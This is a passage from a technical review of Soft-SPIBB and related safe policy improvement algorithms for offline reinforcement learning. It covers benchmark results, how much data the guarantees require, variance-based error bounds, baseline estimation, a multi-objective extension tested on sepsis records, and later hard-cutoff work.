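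Both tasks are small, with 50 and 25 states and at most five actions, and each has a single kind of baseline. With more actions, a typical action would have fewer observations, and the Lower variant's rule of not counting removed probability toward the limit on policy change would affect more of the policy. These experiments do not test whether that would help or hurt.

### The river with continuous positions

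Scholl also tested neural-network versions of five algorithms on a version of the river that doesn't round x, the boat's position in the direction of the waterfall. The boat still moves between five lanes, but x can take any value from 0 up to 5. He reused the method and code of the 2019 helicopter experiment, including its pseudo-counts, but with a smaller network. The baseline was a DQN trained in the simulator, with some randomness then added to its choice of actions, and it scored 2.411.

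Each cell gives the mean over 100 runs, with its standard error in brackets:

| Algorithm | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Π_b-SPIBB (N∧ = 3) | 2.474 (0.003) | 2.483 (0.003) |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB (ε = 0.2) | 2.450 (0.003) | 2.473 (0.003) |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB (ε = 2) | 2.450 (0.004) | 2.464 (0.005) |
| RaMDP | 1.903 (0.054) | 1.767 (0.065) |
| DQN | 1.068 (0.065) | 1.119 (0.062) |

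Only the three restricting algorithms improved on the baseline, by 1.6 to 3.0 per cent. RaMDP, which had the best mean on the river with 25 positions, fell well below the baseline here. The restricting algorithms were also far more consistent. Judging by the standard errors, their single runs typically varied by 0.03 to 0.05, compared with more than 0.5 for RaMDP and DQN.

Π_b-SPIBB, one of the weakest algorithms on the smaller tasks, came first in the SPIBB family at both dataset sizes. Scholl sees no particularly clear preference among the three, but at 3,000 transitions Π_b-SPIBB's lead of 0.024 is about five times the standard error of the difference. The best ε for the Lower variant was a tenth of that for Approx-Soft-SPIBB, so the halving found on the smaller tasks does not hold in general.

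Limited computing time prevented a thorough search for good settings, and a better ε might have changed the ranking. It also limited the number of runs, so a 1%-CVaR would have been based on a single run and would not have been useful. The test therefore supports restricting the policy when a neural network estimates the values, but it gives no reason to prefer the Lower variant in that case.

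## How much data the guarantees need before they say anything useful

The corrected guarantee is empty at the settings that performed best on the random MDPs, δ = 1 and ε = 2. The theorem then holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ = 0, and at γ = 0.95 it allows a loss of εG_max/(1 − γ) = 40G_max. Scholl notes that G_max can be as low as ½ in these environments, but the allowed loss is then still 20, and no policy there can be worse than another by more than 1. Lowering δ alone would not help, because even with G_max = ½ the allowed loss falls below 1 only when ε is below 0.1.

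### The test on the river

Scholl and colleagues therefore repeated the river experiment with settings chosen for the guarantee instead of for performance. They also made the baseline pick a random action in 20 per cent of steps instead of 10. This baseline scores 29.5, and the best possible policy scores 43.1.

Rewards on the river lie between 0 and 4, so at γ = 0.95 every return lies between 0 and 80, and G_max is 40. With ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.01 · 40/0.05 = 8, so the guaranteed floor is 21.5. Scholl considered any lower floor useless, and this one is only slightly above the 20.7 that a uniformly random policy scores.

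Three methods took part. Two were versions of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the algorithm that satisfies the corrected theorem. One used the error function e_Q, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The other used a variance-based error function, built on a bound that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved for averages of independent observations. The third was DUIPI, which penalises uncertain action values and computes its own lower bound from the data. All the bounds were meant to hold in at least 99 per cent of runs. The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs:

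| Steps in dataset | Adv-Approx, Hoeffding | Adv-Approx, Maurer–Pontil | Floor for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

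A million steps is a lot of data for an environment with 25 states and five actions, an average of 8,000 observations per state-action pair. Yet in their worst runs, the Hoeffding version had gained only about a fifth of the possible improvement over the baseline, the Maurer–Pontil version about two fifths, and DUIPI about three fifths.

No run fell below its bound, although a 99 per cent guarantee would have allowed about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose. One reason to expect loose bounds is that the proof assumes every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount, in the harmful direction, at every visit to every state. The proof also ignores nearly all of the estimated gain. Adding back the gain in the starting state, as Scholl proposed, reduced the permitted loss from 8 to 7.73 at best.

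The 1-step version of the algorithm, using Monte Carlo values, gave essentially the same results as the full version. Scholl attributes this to the small ε, which leaves so little room for change that a single improvement step finds the best permitted policy.

Scholl and colleagues also tightened the two settings separately, with a million steps of data:

| Setting | Floor | Hoeffding, 1%-CVaR | Maurer–Pontil, 1%-CVaR |
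|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.005, δ = 0.01 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 | 21.5 | 31.9 | 34.9 |

A smaller margin requires much more data than a higher confidence. Halving ε has the same effect as losing three quarters of the data. Consistent with this, the result of 30.9 lies between the scores that the Hoeffding version reached with 100,000 and 500,000 steps at the original ε. Dividing δ by ten raises e_Q by only 11 per cent, which 23 per cent more data would offset.

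### Why the policy changes so slowly

The budget explains the small gains. Suppose two actions in a state each have N observations, and the algorithm is to move all the probability from one to the other. This change uses 2e_Q of the budget, so it is allowed only if e_Q is at most ε/2 = 0.005. With 125 pairs and δ = 0.01, e_Q is about 4.5/√N, so each action needs about 810,000 observations.

Written in terms of the permitted loss ζ, the requirement is

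N = 8G_max² · log(2|S||A|/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

Halving the permitted loss quadruples the data required. Doubling the horizon 1/(1 − γ) also quadruples it if G_max stays the same. If the returns grow in proportion to the horizon, as they can on a task that never ends, doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by 16, apart from any change in ζ.

Real datasets are less balanced than this. The river baseline takes its preferred action 84 per cent of the time and each of the others 4 per cent of the time. A million steps spread evenly over the 25 states would give each state 40,000 visits, 33,600 with the preferred action and 1,600 with each alternative. The budget of 0.01 would let the algorithm move 0.07 of probability from the preferred action to a better one, raising the better action's probability from 0.04 to 0.11. Moving the whole 0.84 would take 5.3 million visits to a single state.

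The tuned settings for the river, ε = 1 and δ = 1, did not have this difficulty. Lowering both to 0.01 tightens the constraint by a factor of 135, so an algorithm would need about 18,000 times as many observations to be allowed to change the policy as much. The good results in the earlier benchmarks therefore came from policies for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee, even those produced by Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB.

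### An error function that uses the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of observations and their possible range. If two pairs have the same count, one whose returns are always close to 30 gets the same error as one whose returns jump between 0 and 80. Bennett's inequality gives a narrower interval when the variance is low, but it requires the true variance, which is unknown. Maurer and Pontil replaced the true variance with the sample variance. Their proof bounds how far the sample standard deviation is likely to fall below the true one, then uses that bound in Bennett's inequality.

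Scholl turned their bound into an error function for Soft-SPIBB:

e_B(s, a) = 2 · [ √( 2v · log(4|S||A|/δ) / N ) + 7 · log(4|S||A|/δ) / (3(N − 1)) ]

Here N is the number of returns observed for the pair, and v is the sample variance of those returns after division by 2G_max. The corrected theorem also holds with e_B in place of e_Q, because its proof requires only a valid bound on the error of each Monte Carlo estimate.

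The first term shrinks as 1/√N, like e_Q, but it is also proportional to the spread of the returns. The second term is needed because the variance is unknown. It does not depend on the spread, and it shrinks much faster, as 1/N. If all the returns are identical, only the second term remains.

The following values are for the river with δ = 0.01. The middle column assumes returns with a standard deviation of 8, a tenth of their possible range. The last column assumes the largest possible standard deviation, about 40.

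| Observations | Hoeffding | Maurer–Pontil, steady returns | Maurer–Pontil, most variable returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.198 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| 100,000 | 0.0142 | 0.0034 | 0.0152 |

Below about 130 observations, the new error is larger than Hoeffding's no matter how steady the returns are. This probably explains why the new error brought no significant improvement in the tuned benchmarks, where most pairs had few observations. It was clearly better at the same level of safety in the bound test, which needs very large counts. With the steady returns assumed here, moving the 0.84 of probability in the earlier example would take about 420,000 visits to the state instead of 5.3 million.

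The new function also requires a value for G_max before training, whereas e_Q does not. On the river, G_max follows from the rewards, but elsewhere a user may not know it. Scholl suggests estimating it as half the difference between the largest and smallest observed returns. This can only underestimate the smallest valid G_max, which makes e_B too large and the algorithm more cautious than necessary. But the theorem's margin still contains the true G_max, so a user who does not know it cannot tell how large a loss the theorem permits. The user could instead use the general bound R_max/(1 − γ), but this may be far too high.

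### What DUIPI's bound assumes

DUIPI gave the best worst-case performance from 500,000 steps onward, and only its bound ever rose above the baseline. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε fixes the bound below the baseline before training, regardless of the data. DUIPI's bound depends on the variance the algorithm estimates for its final policy, so a user learns it only after training, but more data can raise it.

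The two kinds of algorithm also change the policy differently. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI only removed the baseline's random actions, leaving a policy that always takes the baseline's preferred action and scores 29.7. Its score then rose abruptly, from 30.1 at 100,000 steps to 37.7 at 500,000. Such all-or-nothing switching is typical of algorithms that penalise values.

The bound is less well justified than the corrected theorem. If each true action value is normally distributed around its estimate, setting DUIPI's penalty to ξ = 2.33 standard deviations gives a lower bound that the true value exceeds with 99 per cent probability. Scholl's thesis and the 2022 paper both print the complement of this probability. The bound also relies on an assumed prior distribution for the transition probabilities and on DUIPI's linearised variance estimates, which ignore correlations.

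Scholl's implementation also treats the rewards as known and sets their variance to zero. This is correct on the river, where the boat's position determines the reward, but it means the bound has to account only for uncertainty in the transitions, an advantage the Monte Carlo estimates do not have.

Scholl checked DUIPI's bound at the 99 per cent level and it held in every run, so the approximations were good enough on this river with this baseline. In the tuned experiment on the same river, DUIPI had one of the lowest means, so its variance estimates are not reliable at every setting and amount of data. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent lowered DUIPI's score at 500,000 steps from 37.7 to 35.4 but did not change its score at a million. With less data, DUIPI again produced only the baseline with its random actions removed.

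### The cutoff that Π_b-SPIBB would need

Π_b-SPIBB also has a valid guarantee, and solving its bound for the cutoff gives

N∧ = 32V_max² · log( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

On the river, V_max is about 20 once the values are centred on zero. For the same permitted loss of 8 and δ = 0.05, the cutoff is about 2.07 million observations. Scholl and colleagues give 1,832,114. Their formula omits the square on V_max, and their number matches the correct formula only if δ is 0.95 instead of 0.05.

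The difference does not affect Scholl and colleagues' conclusion that Π_b-SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged. In a given state, the baseline chooses each action it does not prefer 4 per cent of the time, so such an action would reach the cutoff only after about 52 million visits to that state. They therefore left Π_b-SPIBB out of the test.

The cutoff can be compared with the 810,000 observations that Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB needs to move all the probability between two actions. On this river, 32V_max² and 8G_max² happen to be equal, so only the logarithms differ. At the same δ of 0.05, the soft algorithm would need about 680,000 observations, a third of the cutoff, because its error function has no 2^|S| term. It can also make small changes with far fewer observations, while Π_b-SPIBB can make none below the cutoff.

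Scholl and colleagues use a stricter version of the bound than the original by Laroche and colleagues, which subtracts the improvement that the estimated model predicts from the permitted loss. Under the original, a large predicted improvement would allow a lower cutoff. No policy can gain more than 13.6 over the baseline on the river. Even if the model predicted all of that gain, the cutoff for a net loss of at most 8 would still be about 284,000 observations per pair, while the largest dataset averages 8,000. A user also cannot know the predicted improvement before choosing the cutoff and training the policy.

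*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the cutoff by removing the 2^|S| term. It replaces an action that has many possible next states with a chain of two-outcome steps through artificial states. For example, the first step determines whether the next state is s₁ or one of the others, and the second whether it is s₂ or one of the rest. The chain leaves the value of every policy unchanged, and an error bound for two outcomes is much tighter than one for |S| outcomes. The artificial states appear only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same.

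The logarithm in the cutoff then becomes log(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows slowly with the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For the river, this lowers the cutoff from 2.07 million to about 1.18 million. Wienhöft and colleagues derived an even lower cutoff from the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a single probability. In their example with 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million observations per pair. Their bounds still require more than 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice, so in their experiments, which included the river, they kept treating the cutoff as a tuning parameter.

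### One long trajectory

The corrected theorem and the Maurer–Pontil bound both require independence, which the river data lack because each dataset is a single trajectory with overlapping returns. The visit count therefore overstates the evidence under both error functions. When the visits to a pair come in only a few clusters, the observed variance can also be too low, which would further understate the Maurer–Pontil error.

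Scholl's main runs used every return, so strictly speaking the theorem does not establish the floor of 21.5 for them. No run fell below the floor, but this is weak evidence that the correlations are harmless, because the policies stayed close to the baseline at these settings. Even the average of the worst 100 runs never fell below the baseline's score.

Even with Scholl's spacing rule, which keeps only returns at least 90 steps apart, the Maurer–Pontil version did better than the Hoeffding version with all the returns. The rule may have done so little harm because the counts are unequal. In the earlier example with 40,000 visits to a state, if the visits were spread at random, the rule would keep only about 8,300 of the 33,600 returns for the preferred action but about 1,400 of the 1,600 returns for an alternative. The alternative's error accounts for most of the error-weighted change that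 the algorithm limits, so with e_Q, the amount of probability the algorithm could move would fall only from 0.07 to 0.06.

For large policy changes, spacing is a greater obstacle. A million steps can yield at most about 11,000 spaced returns for any one state-action pair, however often the baseline visits it. A complete switch requires 810,000 returns per action, which would take at least 73 million steps to collect.

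## How others have used and compared the method, 2019–2026

### When nobody knows the baseline policy

Soft-SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, but medical records, for example, show only what doctors did, not the policy they followed. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, therefore replaced the baseline with an estimate from the dataset:

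π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

N(s) is the number of recorded transitions from state s. If a state never occurs in the dataset, every action there gets the same probability. The constraint is the same, except that π̂_b replaces π_b.

Using an estimated baseline instead of the true one matters most for actions that the baseline rarely takes. Suppose the baseline takes an action 2 per cent of the time in a state with 50 recorded visits. There is a 36 per cent chance that the action never occurs in the data. If it doesn't, its error is infinite and Soft-SPIBB can't change its probability, which would stay at 0.02 with the true baseline but stays at zero with the estimate.

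The paper's theorem covers any algorithm that already has a safety guarantee with margin ζ and failure probability δ. With the estimated baseline, the margin becomes

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

and the failure probability becomes δ + 2δ′, where N is the number of trajectories. No setting of ε can reduce the added term. As Simão and colleagues point out, this has to be so, since otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy.

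In random MDPs with 50 states and four actions, at γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, the added term is 15.6 for a dataset of 2,000 trajectories, although the performance of any two policies there differs by at most 1. The term falls below 1 only after about 490,000 trajectories.

Simão and colleagues present the theorem as a safety bound for both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, but mention that the original soft bound holds "under some assumptions". Scholl and colleagues noted that this paper is one of two that repeated the original safety claim. The theorem cannot supply the missing proof, because it only adds a term to a guarantee the algorithm must already have.

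Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB has a valid guarantee, but combining it with this theorem would take further work. The proof treats π̂_b as if it had collected the data, on the grounds that it was more likely than the true baseline to produce them. But π̂_b is computed from those data, whereas the existing guarantees assume a baseline fixed beforehand.

### Experiments with the estimated baseline

Simão and colleagues ran Approx-Soft-SPIBB with ε = 0.5 and SPIBB with N∧ = 7 on random MDPs with the strongest baseline, η = 0.9, using 250,000 runs per setting. They were surprised that Soft-SPIBB did better with the estimated baseline than with the true one. They suggest that random errors in the estimate can help on average, because the trained policy benefits when the estimate favours the best action in a state and can learn to avoid the state when the estimate favours a bad one. The estimate also drops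 actions that don't appear in the data, which may help because a good baseline's rare actions tend to be bad.

The results were less encouraging in the worst runs. Simão and colleagues reported the 1%-quantile, the score that 1 per cent of runs fall below, which is a less severe measure than the 1%-CVaR. On small datasets, this quantile was close to the estimated baseline's, which was significantly lower than the true baseline's performance.

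They also repeated the helicopter experiment with 1,000 datasets per algorithm, where the 2019 version had 20. They estimated the baseline in two ways: with a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions, and with ratios of pseudo-counts. Each cell gives the mean reward, the 1%-quantile and the share of runs that beat the true baseline's average of 2.27:

| Algorithm | Baseline supplied | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
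|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 2.99 / 2.31 / 99.0% | 3.54 / 2.82 / 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural network | 2.48 / 1.71 / 76.0% | 3.30 / 2.47 / 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 2.66 / 1.51 / 78.5% | 3.45 / 2.09 / 98.0% |
| SPIBB | True | 2.85 / 1.90 / 92.8% | 3.34 / 2.39 / 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Neural network | 2.29 / 1.43 / 58.2% | 2.97 / 2.15 / 97.3% |
| SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 2.23 / 1.21 / 51.4% | 2.75 / 1.75 / 93.0% |
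| RaMDP | None needed | 0.37 / −0.99 / 0.6% | 3.16 / 0.23 / 87.6% |

The rows with the true baseline strengthen the 2019 evidence. In 2019, the difference between Soft-SPIBB and SPIBB at 3,000 transitions was too small to show which was better. Here the difference is 0.14, about ten times the standard error estimated from the published quantiles.

Soft-SPIBB was also less affected by a poor estimate of the baseline. At 10,000 transitions, the pseudo-count baseline scored 1.26, one point below the true baseline. Using it lowered mean reward by 0.59 for SPIBB but only 0.09 for Soft-SPIBB, probably because SPIBB copies the estimate's mistakes at every state-action pair below the cutoff, while the soft constraint can partly correct them. With 3,000 transitions, however, more than a fifth of the Soft-SPIBB policies trained from an estimated baseline were worse than the policy they were meant to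 improve.

### Several rewards at once

In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) made the most direct later use of the soft constraint. They consider tasks with several rewards, such as one for reaching a goal quickly and another for staying out of danger, and require the new policy to do about as well as the baseline on each. They chose Soft-SPIBB over SPIBB because it performed better in experiments.

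The user gives each reward k a weight λ_k. In every state, a linear program then maximises the weighted sum of the estimated action values under two constraints. One is the usual budget on error-weighted policy change. The other is the advantageous condition, applied to each reward separately:

Σ_a Q̂_k^π_b(s, a) · (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)) ≥ 0 for every k

The separate conditions prevent a large gain on one reward from hiding a loss on another. Adding rewards hardly increases the error function, which grows only with the logarithm of their number.

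With a single reward, Satija and colleagues' algorithm is almost the same as Adv-Exact-Soft-SPIBB, which Scholl had described in his thesis a few weeks earlier. The difference is that Scholl's condition uses Monte Carlo estimates of the action values, while Satija and colleagues use values from the estimated model. They take their guarantee directly from Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper and claim that its limit on the loss holds for every reward at once.

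This claim relies on Theorem 1 and so has the same gap, which their larger error function, e_P, does not close. Their paper appeared before the 2022 publications and does not discuss the problem. The corrected theorem would cover the method if it used Monte Carlo estimates for each reward, the returns for each pair were independent, and the failure probability δ were divided among the rewards.

### What the budget adds in the grid and in sepsis treatment

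Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random 10 × 10 grids with pits, using two rewards. One was for reaching the goal quickly, and the other penalised time in pits. The datasets had 10 to 2,000 trajectories, and the baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either reward.

Satija and colleagues also tested a competing method that kept the advantageous conditions but had no budget, so the comparison shows the budget's effect. That method failed often on small datasets, and less often only as the data grew. They report that the method with the budget kept its failure rate below the permitted 10 per cent at every dataset size, though it failed more often with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1. When they tuned ε, it also improved on the baseline more than a multi-reward version of HCPI did with the same data.

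The claimed guarantee explains little of this success. The largest possible loss is 2V_max, but at γ = 0.99 the guarantee only limits the loss to V_max when ε = 0.01 and to 10V_max when ε = 0.1.

Their second test used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of two treatments into 25 actions. The first reward was +100 or −100 at the end, depending on whether the patient survived. The second subtracted 10 points for every treatment that doctors had given fewer than 10 times in that state. Because nobody could try the policies on patients, Satija and colleagues estimated their performance from held-out records:

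| Policy | Survival score, λ = (1, 0) | Rare-treatment penalty, λ = (1, 0) | Survival score, λ = (1, 1) | Rare-treatment penalty, λ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.78 | 13.58 | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| No constraints | 97.68 | 27.64 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Advantageous conditions only | 91.62 | 15.18 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| Conditions and soft budget | 66.11 | 13.42 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| HCPI | 65.95 | 13.37 | 86.37 | 2.58 |

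When only survival counted, λ = (1, 0), the budget kept the policy close to the doctors' and prevented an increase in rare treatments, but it also removed nearly all of the estimated gain in survival. It is unclear how much of that gain was real, because a score of 97.68 out of a possible 100 is hard to believe for patients this ill. The evidence on rare treatments depends on the estimator, since a second estimator gave a penalty of 13.56 without the budget, slightly below the doctors' 13.58.

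With equal weights, λ = (1, 1), the results with and without the budget are identical to two decimals, probably because the tuned ε was so large that the budget no longer restricted the policy. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors usually give no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, while the multi-reward policy with equal weights did so in 93. Since removing the budget made no difference to the results at these weights, the reduction probably comes from the penalty on rare treatments.

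The clearest evidence for the budget comes from a setting where both weights were zero, so the linear program could return any permitted policy. With only the advantageous conditions, the resulting policy did worse than the doctors on both survival (60.27) and rare treatments (18.40). Adding the budget made it better than the doctors on both (67.73 and 13.24).

Satija and colleagues tuned the settings for this test on a separate part of the patient records, so they did not need a simulator. They warn that all these scores are only a proxy for real performance and that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

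### After the correction: extensions of the hard cutoff

Work on safe policy improvement since 2022 has mostly extended the hard cutoff. Wienhöft and colleagues lowered the cutoff that the theory requires and tested only Basic RL and SPIBB with different cutoffs, not Soft-SPIBB. In their survey of related work, they cite Scholl and colleagues and note that Soft-SPIBB's guarantee relies on "an assumption that rarely holds".

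Their two-outcome steps would not make the soft guarantee hold either, because Assumption 1 can fail even with only two possible next states. The steps also would not improve the corrected theorem, because e_Q has no 2^|S| term to remove.

Several other extensions start from the same rule:

- *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) applies SPIBB to problems where the agent cannot observe the full state, with cutoffs such as 5 and 50.
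- Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, compute the policy only for the states the agent reaches, by simulating possible futures. They prove that the result converges to SPIBB's policy as the number of simulations grows. Their published code lists three versions of SPIBB and no soft one.
- Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, extend that approach to several agents.
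- Engelen and colleagues in 2025 and Galesloot and colleagues in 2026 also build on the set of uncertain pairs that a cutoff defines.

Two possible reasons for this preference are that Π_b-SPIBB has a valid guarantee and a simpler rule. The preference seems to have persisted after the 2022 benchmarks, even though Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB did better in them than the hard-cutoff algorithms.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) replaces the budget with a restriction on individual actions. Its algorithm, DPRL, may choose an action only if the action occurs at least N∧ times in that state and its estimated value is at least the baseline's average there. If no action qualifies, DPRL leaves the decision to whoever was making it before, such as a doctor, so it doesn't need the baseline's probabilities.

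DPRL has no budget, but like the corrected version of Soft-SPIBB, it requires chosen actions to look advantageous under the baseline's values. Its version for continuous states also estimates those values by averaging observed returns, as corrected Soft-SPIBB does. The analysis of that version counts at most one return per trajectory, as Scholl proposed for repeated visits.

Sharma and colleagues motivate the method with an environment where a frequently tried action leads to many rarely visited states with good outcomes. Penalising uncertainty in every later state makes the action look bad, even though its returns are well documented. Scholl's counterexample to Assumption 1 has the same structure, but the soft budget itself would allow a large increase in the action's probability.

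Their account of the earlier literature is less precise. They describe the guarantees of SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB together and say that both hold when rarely observed pairs follow the baseline, which is SPIBB's hard-cutoff rule. They credit Scholl and colleagues with "additional guarantees" but don't mention that the same work refuted the original claim for Soft-SPIBB. Neither they nor Wienhöft and colleagues mention a reply or erratum from Nadjahi and colleagues, or any theory for the soft constraint newer than the 2022 correction.

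Sharma and colleagues also object that SPIBB performs much worse when the baseline has to be estimated. The helicopter results support this for SPIBB's hard cutoff, but less so for Soft-SPIBB, whose performance dropped less than SPIBB's with both kinds of estimate and at both dataset sizes.
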